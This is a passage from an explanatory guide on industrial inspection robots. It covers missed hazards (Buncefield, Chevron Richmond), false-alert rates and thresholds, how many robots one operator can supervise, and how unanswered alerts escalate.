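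A robot can also miss a hazard inside a pipe. On 6 August 2012, a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and a cloud of hot oil vapour engulfed 19 employees, all of whom survived. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) explains that sulphur compounds in the oil had gradually thinned the steel. Steel with less than 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than steel with more, and the 52-inch-long piece that burst contained 0.01%.

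The next piece of pipe upstream contained 0.16% silicon and had thinned considerably less. An inspector who measured the wall there could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the pipe a short distance away was also sound. The Board concluded that inspectors must check every component to assess such a line properly. An ordinary or thermal camera on a robot doesn't measure wall thickness.

### Missing and faulty sensors

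A robot without the right sensor can record a normal result in front of a hazard. Oil that escapes under pressure can form a very flammable mist, and according to HSE, gas detectors don't seem able to detect it. Gas sensing is an optional extra on ANYmal X, so two of these robots on the same route may differ in whether they can measure gas.

An acoustic sensor detects the ultrasonic noise of gas escaping under pressure, usually from a source above about 2 bar. HSE warns that such sensors don't respond to vapour from a pool of liquid at low pressure. The petrol at Buncefield was spilling out of vents in the tank roof, so an acoustic sensor might well have detected nothing while the vapour cloud spread. It could also miss a leak if someone had set its sensitivity too low while trying to suppress background noise.

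Suitable sensors can also deteriorate, sometimes while their readings still look normal. The Buncefield gauge had stuck intermittently since the tank was serviced in August 2005, and neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractor responded effectively. A sensor that keeps sending an old reading is more dangerous than one that stops sending data, because the old reading is plausible and stays below every limit, while missing data is fairly easy to notice.

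### What a person notices without being asked

A technician walking to a pump may smell petrol, hear a hiss from the other side of the walkway or notice a loose handrail, even though the checklist mentions only the pump. Robot software checks only for what its rules and questions cover, so a strange white mist may be clearly visible in a photograph and still produce no alert.

Similarly, at Buncefield, closed-circuit cameras recorded white vapour coming from around the tank, but staff learned of the cloud from tanker drivers waiting to fill up and members of the public outside the site, none of whom were there to inspect anything. At Richmond, too, workers found the leak before the pipe burst, when it was still a relatively small drip, according to the trade publication ISHN.

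Offshore records suggest that people often find leaks that automatic detectors miss. Offshore's *Report investigates trend in increasing hydrocarbon releases* summarises a study by HSE's laboratory of major and significant oil and gas releases between 2001 and 2007. Automatic systems missed a significant proportion of the releases that operators eventually discovered, most often by sight, closely followed by sound and smell. The summary gives no percentages, and nobody can count the leaks that people walked past without noticing, so the study does not show that people detect leaks better than automatic systems do.

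Technicians are clearly worse than robots at detecting some hazards. They can't smell carbon dioxide at ordinary concentrations, for example, but Roberta's gas sensor would register a rise. They also can't see heat, and they get tired of looking at the same healthy pumps every day.

Replacing human rounds with a robot can remove observers whom nobody had counted as part of the safety system. HSE notes that a leak may go undetected for some time on a normally unattended installation. A company planning to replace human rounds should therefore count the problems in its old incident reports that people found by chance while doing something else.

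### Testing whether no alert means no hazard

Operators can use several measures to judge how much to trust a robot that reports no hazards. The evidence for these measures comes mainly from fixed safety systems, because inspection robots are newer, and no measure covers every kind of missed hazard.

Staff can test whether a robot patrol misses hazards by planting harmless imitations of them and checking whether alerts arrive. For example, they might stick a heating pad on a motor housing, pour water on the floor or cover a gauge with a printed dial showing a dangerous reading. This tests everything from the camera to the operator's screen, provided that the people receiving the alerts don't know about it in advance. If the robot finds all of *n* planted defects, the true miss rate for defects of that kind is probably below about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). For example, if it finds all 30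 of 30, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

Planted defects tend to be ones that somebody thought of, in places that are easy to reach, so results from them may be too optimistic. The gap between 97% detection in simulated offshore leaks and 51.5% in recorded ones is a reason for caution, although different detector layouts may explain part of it. Testing can also leave equipment disabled. The backup switch at Buncefield had a lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The maintenance contractor's staff thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and didn't fit one, so the periodic tests left the switch effectively inoperable. Someone should confirm after each test that the robot's settings and the equipment are back to normal.

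**Human review of "normal" results.** A person who reviews a random sample of the checks that the software passed can find a misread gauge, a dirty lens or a badly worded question, but this is a weak way to find rare hazards. Roberta makes about 5,400 checks in 30 days. If a reviewer examined 300 of them and found no missed hazard, the true rate of missed hazards could still be as high as 1%, or 54 checks in the month. Reviewing thousands of pictures would narrow the estimate, but people are bad at spotting rare targets in long runs of normal images.

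A better plan is to review a small random sample of results, plus those most likely to be wrong, such as readings just inside a limit, blurred pictures and checks made after a software update. The two groups need separate records because the error rate in the suspicious group doesn't apply to the rest. Reviewers still can't find hazards that the pictures don't show.

**Warnings about missed rounds and checks.** The system should raise an alert whenever the result of an expected check fails to arrive. Tracking only completed rounds is not enough, because a robot may finish its route but skip one blocked valve. The deadline for each result should allow for late uploads without being too long. If a robot visits a pump every six hours but the warning comes only after 24, the operator could go most of a day without knowing that nobody has checked the pump. These warnings show only whether the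 visit took place, but they take little effort to add and should rarely be left out.

Staff can check the robot's sensors by exposing the gas sensor to a known concentration of test gas, or by having the robot photograph a reference gauge and a plate at a known temperature on every round. Software can also look for readings that make no physical sense. At Buncefield, the recorded level stayed flat while petrol was flowing into the tank, and a simple comparison of the two could have raised a warning more than two hours before the overflow. A sensor that passes these checks is working, but it may still be pointing the wrong way or be unsuitable for the hazard.

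Technicians who still make rounds can go where the robot can't and notice things that nobody put on its list. Their findings also provide a rough estimate of how much the robot misses. If technicians find 20 persistent hazards in a year at places on the robot's route, and the robot had already reported 12 of them, its detection rate for that kind of hazard is about 60%. The estimate is too high if some hazards are hard for both people and robots to detect. Technicians whose findings are used for the estimate should make their rounds before seeing the robot's results.

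The people on these rounds can carry instruments too. HSE strongly recommends looking for small leaks during normal maintenance and says that hand-held ultrasonic detectors have proved very effective at finding them, for instance at weeping flanges. At an unstaffed terminal, each round sends someone back into the area the robot was meant to keep people out of, so it makes sense to concentrate human rounds on areas the robot can't cover and combine them with maintenance visits that are needed anyway.

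## False alerts, thresholds and how much one person can supervise

More sensitive limits also produce more false alerts, so a plant has to decide how many it can accept. That number depends on how common hazards are, the consequences of each kind of mistake and how much time the operator has.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A robot makes 1,200 checks a day, and 1 in 2,000 involves a hazard. The software detects 95% of hazards and wrongly flags 2% of normal checks.

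| | Checks a day | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| No hazard | 1,199.4 | 24.0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 24.6 |

The positive predictive value is 0.57 ÷ 24.6, or about 2.3%. In a week the operator receives about 172 alerts, of which 4 are real. The software is correct on 98% of checks, yet almost 98% of its alerts are false, because normal checks are far more common than hazards. It also misses a hazard about once every 33 days.

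Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of inputs:

positive predictive value = (h × d) ÷ (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Here *h* is the share of checks with a hazard, *d* is the share of hazards that the software detects, and *f* is the share of normal checks that it flags. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Change to the example | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|
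| None | 2.3% |
| Software detects 100% of hazards instead of 95% | 2.4% |
| Software flags 1% of normal checks instead of 2% | 4.5% |
| Software flags 0.2% of normal checks | 19% |
| Hazards are ten times as common | 19% |

Of the inputs a designer can change, the share of normal checks wrongly flagged has by far the largest effect on the proportion of alerts that are real. Perfect detection makes almost no difference. For half the alerts to be real, the share of normal checks flagged would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one in 2,100. A buyer who knows only a vendor's advertised detection rate can therefore infer very little about how many false alerts to expect.

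Positive predictive value depends just as much on how common hazards are, and that varies by plant. The same robot will have a lower positive predictive value at a well-maintained site than at a neglected one. If a plant repairs the faults its alerts identify, the value falls further, even though the software is no worse.

False alerts tend to come from the same few places, which the formula doesn't show. Hollifield, a consultant who sits on the committee for the American alarm standard, writes in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* that 10 to 30 individual alarm settings commonly produce 60–80% of all alarms in process plants. A robot's equivalent might be a check on a gauge that reflects the sun every afternoon. If five such checks caused 16 of the 24 daily false alerts, fixing them would raise the positive predictive value to almost 7% without any improvement in the detector.

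Real faults can also cause repeated alerts. If a spare part for an overheating motor takes three weeks to arrive and a robot inspects the motor four times a day, the known fault can produce 84 alerts. Software should merge these into one open case but still raise a new alert if the motor gets hotter.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the software can estimate the probability *p* that a reading comes from a hazard. If it raises an alert, the plant bears the cost of a false alert with probability 1 − *p*. If it doesn't, the plant bears the cost of a missed hazard with probability *p*. An alert is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss is the larger of the two:

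p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false)

which rearranges to:

p > C(false) ÷ (C(false) + C(miss))

If a false alert costs $20 of somebody's time and a missed hazard costs $20,000, an alert is worth sending when the probability of a hazard is above 20 ÷ 20,020, or about 0.1%. Out of 1,000 alerts at this threshold, 999 are false and cost $19,980, while the remaining one saves $20,000. An operator who sees only these alerts will reasonably conclude that the system is useless, even though the alerts save slightly more than they cost.

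Most alerts are well above the threshold, so their average probability is higher than 0.1%. To see the effect over a whole day, assume that normal readings follow a bell curve and that a hazard raises the average reading by 3.7 standard deviations without changing the scatter. With these assumptions, a limit 2.05 standard deviations above the normal average reproduces the 95% and 2% in the example. Other limits give these results for one robot:

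| Limit, in standard deviations above normal | False alerts a day | Missed hazards a year | Positive predictive value | Cost of both mistakes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 80 | 3 | 0.7% | $1,770 |
| 2.05 | 24 | 11 | 2.3% | $1,080 |
| 2.5 | 7 | 25 | 6.7% | $1,530 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 53 | 22% | $2,940 |

The cheapest limit is almost exactly the one in the example, which produces 24 false alerts a day. A limit of 3 would make each alert far more likely to be real, but it would nearly triple the cost because the robot would miss 42 more hazards a year. Raising the limit can therefore be a mistake even when an operator correctly complains that 98% of the alerts are false.

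The rule holds only if every alert about a real hazard prevents the whole loss, which may not be true in practice. If operators dismiss half of the real alerts, each alert is worth half as much, and the threshold doubles to about 0.2%. The rule also requires a true probability, but many detectors produce only a score. To test whether readings with a stated probability of 0.1% involve a hazard 1 time in 1,000, staff would have to follow up several thousand of them.

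Different hazards also need different thresholds. If missing a puddle costs $500 and missing a gas leak costs $2 million, the threshold is about 4% for puddles and 0.001% for gas. In the worked example, the probability of a hazard is still about 0.003% after the software has judged a check normal, so for a hazard as costly as a gas leak, the rule would require an alert on every check. The robot's check is then too weak to be the main protection against that hazard, and the plant needs something better, such as well-placed fixed detectors.

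### When attention runs short

The $20 cost of a false alert is realistic only while the operator has time to spare. Twenty robots like the one in the example produce about 490 alerts a day (20 an hour), and only about 11 are real each day. If one person is always on duty and spends two minutes on each alert, the alerts take up 68% of their time.

That workload is close to the limit people can sustain. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. One more robot would put this operator over 70%.

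Well before operators run out of time completely, alerts start to queue. If alerts arrive at random, each takes *t* minutes, and the operator is busy for a share *u* of the time, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on an alert:

average wait = t × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

| Robots | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 2 minutes |
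| 25 | 85% | 6 minutes |
| 28 | 95% | 21 minutes |
| 30 | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

A false alert takes the operator two minutes to dismiss. With 20 robots it has little other effect, but with 28 it also delays every alert behind it in the queue, and one of those may be a gas leak. The harm from a false alert therefore rises steeply as the operator gets busier.

If the cost of a false alert rises from $20 to $200, the best threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%. In the bell-curve model, this cuts false alerts from 24 to about 5 a day per robot, but missed hazards rise from 11 to 33 a year. At $20,000 each, the 22 extra misses cost $440,000 a year per robot, which would pay for several more operators. Raising the threshold is the right response to a shortage of operator attention only if the plant can't relieve the shortage more cheaply by hiring staff, fixing the checks that cause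 the most false alerts, or having the robot take a second look before alerting anyone.

### Control-room alarm benchmarks

Process plants have had too many alarms for decades. The usual limits now come from the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users. An alarm in a process plant is narrower than a robot's alert. Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard* quotes the ISA definition, in which an alarm signals a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a response".

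The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles the alarm-rate benchmarks. In steady operation, the target is an average of about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator console. About two is sub-optimal, and more than two is poor. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Under the ISA and IEC benchmarks, an alarm system should be in flood less than 1% of the time.

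The twenty robots produce an average of 3.4 alerts per ten minutes, which would count as poor but not as a flood. Taken literally, the target of one alarm per ten minutes would allow one person to supervise about 6 robots. Hollifield gives two per ten minutes, or roughly 300 a day, as the "maximum manageable", which would allow just under 12.

These averages can hide dangerous peaks. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, or 0.96 per ten minutes, which looks excellent, but that included floods of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and 134 in 30 minutes. He treats any alarms beyond ten in ten minutes as likely to be missed, and estimates that the operator missed 182.

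Robot fleets can easily create peaks of this kind. If all twenty robots made four rounds a day at the same times and uploaded their results at the end, the operator would get more than 120 alerts at once. Staggering the rounds would prevent this, but it wouldn't help when rain sets off every check for puddles on the site.

The benchmark of one alarm per ten minutes applies only partly to reviewing a robot's images, mainly because an image requires different work from an alarm. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, an operator needs ten minutes on average to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the process recover. Dismissing a photograph of a shadow that the software misclassified as a puddle may take 20 seconds, with nothing to correct afterwards.

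Even ordinary alarms take very different amounts of work. Hollifield compares a stopped pump, which the operator restarts or replaces with the spare, with a high level in a tank that has three inlets and three outlets. An operator can deal with several stopped pumps in ten minutes but perhaps only a few such tank alarms in an hour, because any combination of the six flows could be the cause. Robot alerts vary in the same way. A missing fire extinguisher is obvious from the picture, while a strange noise from a gearbox may take half an hour and a call to a specialist to diagnose.

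For the fleet of twenty robots, the time per alert makes all the difference:

| Time per alert | Work a day | People needed on duty at all times, each busy 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4 hours | 0.2 |
| 2 minutes | 16 hours | 1.0 |
| 10 minutes | 82 hours | 4.9 |

Many image alerts can also wait. If a bearing is wearing out over weeks, an engineer can review its pictures in a batch the next morning, but a rising tank level can't wait that long. But a control-room operator may already receive an alarm from the plant every ten minutes, so the robots' alerts add to a full workload. Alarm benchmarks also don't measure the fatigue of reviewing image after image of healthy equipment.

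The IChemE Safety Centre warns that its benchmarks are for process industries with central control rooms and that others need to adapt them. The benchmarks are widely used, but the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, which gives 12 alarms an hour as the maximum manageable, says the published targets still need human-factors research to validate them. A site with inspection robots should treat the benchmarks as a rough warning level and measure how long its own operators take to handle alerts.

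### Robots per person

The number of robots that one person can effectively supervise is the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a formula for it, which researchers usually write as:

robots per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. While the person helps one robot, the others can run by themselves, and the "+ 1" counts the robot being helped. Olsen and Goodrich wrote of interaction "effort" because much of the interaction is thinking, which is hard to time.

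The robot in the worked example raises an alert every 59 minutes on average. If handling an alert takes 5 minutes, the operator can neglect the robot for the other 54, and the fan-out is 54 ÷ 5 + 1, or about 12 robots. But with 12 robots, the operator would spend the whole hour handling alerts, without a pause. Keeping the operator busy no more than 70% of the time reduces the number to 8.

The formula also leaves out waiting. Alerts don't arrive in turn, so one robot may need help while the operator is busy with another, and an operator who has lost track of the fleet may not notice that a robot needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added both kinds of delay to the formula:

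robots per person = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of 8 minutes, the example gives 54 ÷ 13 + 1, or about 5 robots instead of 12.

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version in a simulated military mission in which one person supervised four drones. The drones flew themselves to their targets, while the person monitored their progress, changed their plans when something unexpected happened and carried out some critical actions by hand, such as firing. Including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost awareness of the situation. When the drones were highly automated and needed the operator only for exceptions, the prediction still fell by 36%. Reductions of this size would lower a prediction of 12 inspection robots per person to about 4 or 8. The comparison is loose, since a drone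 close to its target needs attention sooner than most photographs of a valve do, but it suggests that more automation solves only part of the problem.

Even an operator who notices an alert at once needs time to understand the situation. Someone who turns from a pump on one site to a compressor on another has to work out where the robot is, what it measured and whether that compressor always runs hot. Olsen and Goodrich think that regaining context is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. It also makes interaction time grow with the fleet. If interaction time rises from 5 to 7 minutes in the worked example, the original formula gives about 8 robots instead of 12.

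Software can save the operator some time by choosing what to show next, but a poor choice can be worse than none. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a guard with many security cameras. Showing each camera in turn gives a fast intruder a good chance of going unseen. Showing the cameras with the most movement works better, except in a windstorm, when the guard sees only waving trees. A list of robot alerts sorted by score has the same weakness, because a flapping tarpaulin might stay at the top all day.

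Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured it by leaving simulated robots alone until they reached their goals or got stuck. The results were consistently too high because real users stepped in before a robot got stuck and gave it shorter tasks when they didn't trust it. Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot works before it stops making progress or receives a new command. A vendor's figure for how long its robot can run alone is therefore a poor guide to how often a cautious operator will intervene.

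The formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, has a more serious flaw for inspection robots. Raising the alert limit lengthens the time between alerts, which increases fan-out even though the robots miss more hazards. A robot with a broken gas sensor might need no attention for months, so by the formula one person could supervise hundreds of them. A fan-out figure is useful only alongside the share of hazards that the robots and the operator together find.

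### Measured runs and assumed ratios

Tests on real robots have more often measured how long the robots can run without help than how many of them one person can supervise. *AutoInspect*, by Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, reports two long trials that the University of Oxford and the UK Atomic Energy Authority ran at Culham in Oxfordshire. Both trials used the AutoInspect software for autonomous inspection on Boston Dynamics' Spot robot. One was at a robotics test facility in 2023, and the other was in 2024 in the hall that houses the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion reactor.

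| | Test facility | JET |
|---|---|---|
| Length of trial | 49 days | 35 days |
| Longest run without a serious or fatal intervention | 14 days | 15 days |
| Serious interventions (changing or restarting a component) | 9 | 1 |
| Fatal interventions (restarting all the software or the hardware) | 4 | 5 |
| Average time between them, as reported | 78 hours | 140 hours |
| Missions | 84 | 81 |
| Time spent on missions | 13 hours | 19.5 hours |
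| Successful inspection actions | 673 of 730 | 571 of 653 |

The table leaves out minor interventions, such as edits to the robot's map, which Staniaszek and colleagues don't count as interruptions. The 78 hours don't quite match the other figures, since 49 days divided by 13 interventions is about 90 hours.

The robot went two weeks without a serious intervention, but it spent most of that time on its dock. It usually ran two missions a day, averaging about 12 minutes each at the test facility and 20 at JET. At JET it was on a mission for only about 2% of the trial, so there was one serious or fatal intervention for every 3.3 hours of missions.

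This greatly changes the fan-out. If an intervention takes an hour, a neglect time of 140 hours gives 141 robots per person. If robots worked around the clock and needed help every 3.3 hours, one person could supervise about 4. The true figure is probably in between, because some faults depend on how much the robot walks and others don't. For example, all five fatal interventions at JET came from a monitoring program that sometimes shut down the robot's software when operators reconnected to it. The team noticed the bug there because construction and maintenance work led operators to connect more often.

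The trials also provide little evidence about the workload from alerts. The interventions were responses to faults in the robot system, such as a failed camera driver or a robot that had lost track of its position. The robot took pictures and measured temperature, humidity and, at JET, gamma radiation, but Staniaszek and colleagues don't report how many findings needed a person's judgement or how long those judgements took.

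Planners who need a ratio of robots to people may assume one. *Optimized Human-Robot Co-Dispatch Planning for Petro-Site Surveillance under Varying Criticalities* (Khatim and Arief, 2026) models security patrols at a large petroleum complex in Saudi Arabia. The program chooses where to build command centres and how many people and robots to put in each, so that every site is covered at the lowest cost. Its three scenarios assume one person for every 3, 5 or 10 robots, to represent different levels of technological maturity. Khatim and Arief didn't measure whether one person can supervise ten robots, and they describe the fixed ratio as a deliberate simplification that leaves out workload and trust.

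In the smaller test case, with 50 sites, costs fall by 27% between the 1:3 and 1:10 scenarios, from $692,450 to $508,000. The 1:10 scenario also makes robots 20% cheaper and changes how much of each site's work needs people, so the supervision ratio doesn't explain the whole drop.

The staffing figures suggest that the ratio of operators to robots hardly matters in this case. The 1:3 scenario uses 149 people and 207 robots, although the ratio alone would require only 69 people. The 1:10 scenario uses 98 people and 256 robots, although the ratio alone would require only 26 people. Most of the people are included because the model assigns part of the patrol work to humans, so a plant can't use the 27% to estimate what it would save by giving each operator more robots.

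A plant can measure how many robots one operator can supervise by adding robots gradually until the team's performance stops improving, one of the methods Olsen and Goodrich describe for finding the fan-out. For inspection, performance should include how many planted defects the operator correctly identifies and how long each defect waits for the operator's attention. If a sixth robot covers more equipment but the average wait for a planted leak rises from 5 minutes to 40, the plant needs another operator or fewer false alerts before it adds a seventh.

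## Who receives an alert and what happens if nobody answers

An operator who is busy with one alert may not reach the next in time, and someone else then has to take it. *Escalation* means passing an alert to another person or a higher authority because it is severe or because nobody has answered. A plant needs to decide in advance who receives the alert next and how long each person has to answer. It also needs a *default action*, which the system takes if nobody answers in time.

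### From raised to closed

An escalation path is easiest to design if every alert is always in exactly one state and each open state has a holder who must move the alert to its next state. The example below, which is not a published standard, would suit a plant with a control room.

| State | Who holds the alert | Clock | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised: software has judged a check abnormal | The robot system | Seconds to deliver it | Try another channel and report the fault |
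| Delivered: the message is on a screen or phone | The first recipient | Minutes to acknowledge it | Pass it to the next person |
| Acknowledged: a person has accepted it | That person | Minutes to start the review | Pass it to the next person |
| Under review: the person is gathering evidence | The same person | Set by the alert's priority | A supervisor takes over, or the default action starts |
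| Confirmed | Whoever can order a response | Set by the alert's priority | Pass it to someone with more authority |
| Dismissed | Nobody, but the record keeps a name and a reason | None | – |
| Acted on: a response or repair is under way | The field responder or maintenance team | The date the work is due | Remind the planner and the operator |
| Closed: someone has verified that the hazard is gone | Nobody | None | – |

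Software can easily verify that an alert reached a phone, but the phone's owner may be asleep. Acknowledgement is better evidence that someone is handling the alert, though an operator may press the button to silence a noise and then take a call about something else. If acknowledging an alert stops every timer, that one press can permanently end the escalation, even if nobody has reviewed the alert. The review therefore needs its own time limit.

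When an alert is handed over, the previous holder should stay responsible for it until the next one accepts it. Otherwise, there will be minutes when nobody is responsible for the alert because everyone assumes someone else is.

### Setting the priority

The priority of an alert determines how long the clocks run. It depends on how bad the consequences would be if the hazard were real, and on how much time people have to prevent them:

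time left to decide = time from reading to harm − delivery time − time to carry out the response

Suppose gas from a leak could build up to a dangerous level 30 minutes after the reading, and closing the right valves takes 12 minutes. If the alert arrives within a minute, people have 17 minutes to acknowledge and review it. If the robot was offline and uploaded the reading 20 minutes late, even an immediate response would close the valves 2 minutes too late to prevent the build-up, and the useful response is to evacuate the area.

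A simple grid combines severity and time:

| Possible consequence | Minutes to respond | Hours to respond | Days or weeks to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | Urgent: gas beside a running compressor | High: a blocked escape route before the next shift | Medium: a corroding walkway support |
| Serious damage or lost production | High: a motor heating up fast | Medium: oil running low in a gearbox | Low: a wearing bearing |
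| Minor damage | Medium: water spreading towards stored goods | Low: an overflowing bin | Low: a faded label |

A corroding support could kill someone, but if it will hold for weeks, there is no need to wake an engineer at 3 a.m. The follow-up does need a firm date, because people easily forget severe hazards that develop slowly. A doubtful reading should keep the priority of the hazard it might indicate until someone has reviewed it. If the software lowers the priority of doubtful readings, a doubtful gas reading goes to the bottom of the list and may be reviewed too late.

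Boston Dynamics' *Protocol Documentation*, the reference for programmers who work with Spot, contains a scale for alerts:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1, information | No action needed |
| 2, warning | An error may follow later if nobody acts |
| 3, error | Action required; the error is fatal to operation |
| 4, critical | Action required immediately |

The scale also has a level 0 for unknown severity, which programmers are told not to use. If it occurs, the software must assume the highest severity. That is the right choice for a missing value, since a wrong assumption causes only one unnecessary interruption. The scale is less helpful for hazards, because "fatal to operation" describes a machine that has stopped working. A blocked fire exit doesn't stop a machine, so each plant has to decide which level to give it.

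### Alarm, message or work order

An alert can go to the control room as an alarm, to a named person as a message, or to the maintenance department as a work order. The three routes differ mostly in who must look at the alert and how soon.

| Destination | Suitable for | Who responds | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room alarm | Hazards that need a response within minutes | Whoever is on duty | The operator misses it among other alarms |
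| Message to a named person | Findings that need a specialist within hours | That person or a deputy | The person is on leave or has changed jobs |
| Maintenance work order | Repairs that can wait for days or weeks | A planner, then a technician | It sits in a backlog while the fault gets worse |

The main advantage of a control-room alarm is that somebody is always at the desk to receive it. However, control rooms can handle only about one alarm every ten minutes, so a plant can't send every robot finding there. A message to one engineer spares the operator, but it needs a time limit for replying and a deputy to contact if the engineer doesn't answer. A message to a group of twelve may go unanswered because each person may assume that another has replied.

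The same hazard can be reported to more than one place. A gas leak first triggers an alarm, and a work order for the worn gasket follows once the area is safe. Reporting the leak only to maintenance would be a serious mistake, because a planner may not open the list of work orders until Monday.

### When the robot is the problem

An alert that a robot is stuck, lost or lying on its side should go to the team that supervises the robots' movement, which may not be the team that reviews the readings.

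Spot has a well-developed path for such faults. Boston Dynamics' *Autowalk Service* describes a mission as a list of places to go and things to do there, with separate instructions for failing to reach a place and failing to do the task. The robot can retry a set number of times. If it still fails, the operator sees a question with the possible responses and has a set time to choose one, at least 10 seconds. With no answer, according to Boston Dynamics, the robot does one of the following, as the mission's author has chosen:

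- It sits down and powers off.
- It carries on with the next task if it can.
- It returns to its dock and ends the mission.
- It returns to its dock and tries again later, after at least 60 seconds.

Powering off, which Boston Dynamics calls the safest option, prevents the robot from walking into anyone. It is not the safest option for the plant, because the robot stops taking readings and may be lying across an escape route. Carrying on can also leave a gap in the inspection, so the hazard path should receive a list of unchecked equipment whichever default the robot uses.

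With Boston Dynamics' *Mission Service*, a robot can ask a "supervisor" a question during a mission, such as whether it is safe to cross the street. The supervisor can be an operator or an automated process, so a log that records only the answer doesn't show whether a person gave it.

Losing contact is a special case because the robot can complete a mission, once started, without communicating with anyone. Spot's Keepalive Service works like a dead man's switch. If a program fails to check in on time, the robot carries out preset actions, according to Boston Dynamics. Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* describes another feature, which moves the robot autonomously after it loses contact. The company warns that the robot may travel unexpected distances, which can endanger people nearby. If the robot finishes this movement without regaining contact, the normal response to lost communications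 begins.

Sometimes an alert concerns both the robot team and the control room. If a robot measures gas beside a compressor and then stops transmitting, the robot team may see a routine network fault. The control room should remain responsible for the gas reading and treat it as more urgent after contact is lost, since no further readings are coming.

### A gas reading, minute by minute

Suppose a robot beside a compressor measures methane at 20% of its lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration in air that can burn. There should be almost no methane there. The times in this example are invented but realistic for a plant with people on site.

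| Minutes after the reading | If nobody has acknowledged the alert | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| 0:15 | An alarm appears in the control room | Control-room operator |
| 2:15 | The system phones the shift supervisor | Shift supervisor |
| 4:15 | The system phones the duty manager | Duty manager |
| 7:15 | The default action starts | Robot system |

The default action here switches on warning lights and a sounder at the entrances to the compressor area, blocks new work permits for the area, and calls the site's emergency number with a recorded message. It leaves the compressor running. A plant needs to decide separately, before an alert arrives, whether software may ever stop equipment without approval.

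A good default action is useful if the alert is real and easy to undo if the alert is false. If a plant doesn't choose a default, the default is to do nothing. Until 7:15, the robot needs a person's approval to act (human in the loop), and after that it can act on its own while people supervise and can intervene (human on the loop).

If the operator acknowledges the alarm after one minute, they have perhaps five more minutes to review it and decide. If they have not decided by minute six, the shift supervisor gets the alert even though the operator acknowledged it.

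The system could instead call all three people at once and start the default action after about three minutes. But each false alert would then interrupt two extra people, who would soon start ignoring the calls, so simultaneous calls make the most sense for urgent alerts. Even then, only fixed detectors and an automatic safety system can respond in time to gas that might ignite within seconds.

### Why the tiers fail together

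Suppose each of the three people answers in time with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If three people each miss 1 alert in 10, and their misses are independent, 1 alert in 1,000 goes unanswered. A fourth person would make it 1 in 10,000. The actual rates would be much higher, because the same event can stop several people from answering.

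Take a network failure that blocks every message 1% of the time. To keep the comparison fair, let each person still answer 90% of all alerts. Each then misses about 9.1% of alerts while the network is working, and the chance that all *n* people miss one is:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0909ⁿ

| People who may answer | Unanswered if independent | Unanswered with the shared network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
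| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |

When an alert goes to three people, it goes unanswered almost eleven times as often as the simple calculation suggests, even though each person is as reliable as before. Adding a fourth person hardly helps, and no number of people can bring the rate below 1 in 100. Sending alerts by a second route that doesn't use the network, such as the plant's radio, would help far more. The Buncefield tank had the same weakness, because its three alarms all relied on one gauge.

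Shift changes have a similar effect if the operator and the supervisor hand over at the same time. Staggering the two handovers by half an hour takes little effort. The outgoing operator can also keep each open alert until the incoming operator has accepted it by name.

A site emergency is the worst shared cause of unanswered alerts because it makes alerts more likely when people can't answer them. During a fire, the operator, supervisor and duty manager are all busy, and the robot may be the first to detect gas spreading on the other side of the plant. If emergencies take up 0.1% of the year but produce 10% of the urgent alerts, and nobody can answer during an emergency, at least 1 urgent alert in 10 goes unanswered. An average taken over quiet weeks would not show this. Plants should include a robot alert in some of their emergency exercises, ideally when staff are busiest.

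The rate also determines how often the default action starts. The robot in the earlier example raised 24.6 alerts a day, nearly all of them false. If every alert followed this path, the default action would start about once every 41 days with independent failures, but about once every 4 days with the shared network. People would soon ignore a sounder that goes off twice a week without cause, so only alerts about serious hazards should trigger it.

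If the alert and the default action depend on the same network, a network failure stops both. The safest arrangement is to send a regular signal to the equipment at the area entrance, which warns people when the signal stops.

### Orbit's alert queue

Orbit, the software that manages Spot, handles the first and last parts of an alert's path better than the middle. Boston Dynamics' *About Orbit (formerly Scout)* shows that Orbit records the equipment, measurements, severity and status (such as "open") for each alert, along with who last changed the status and when.

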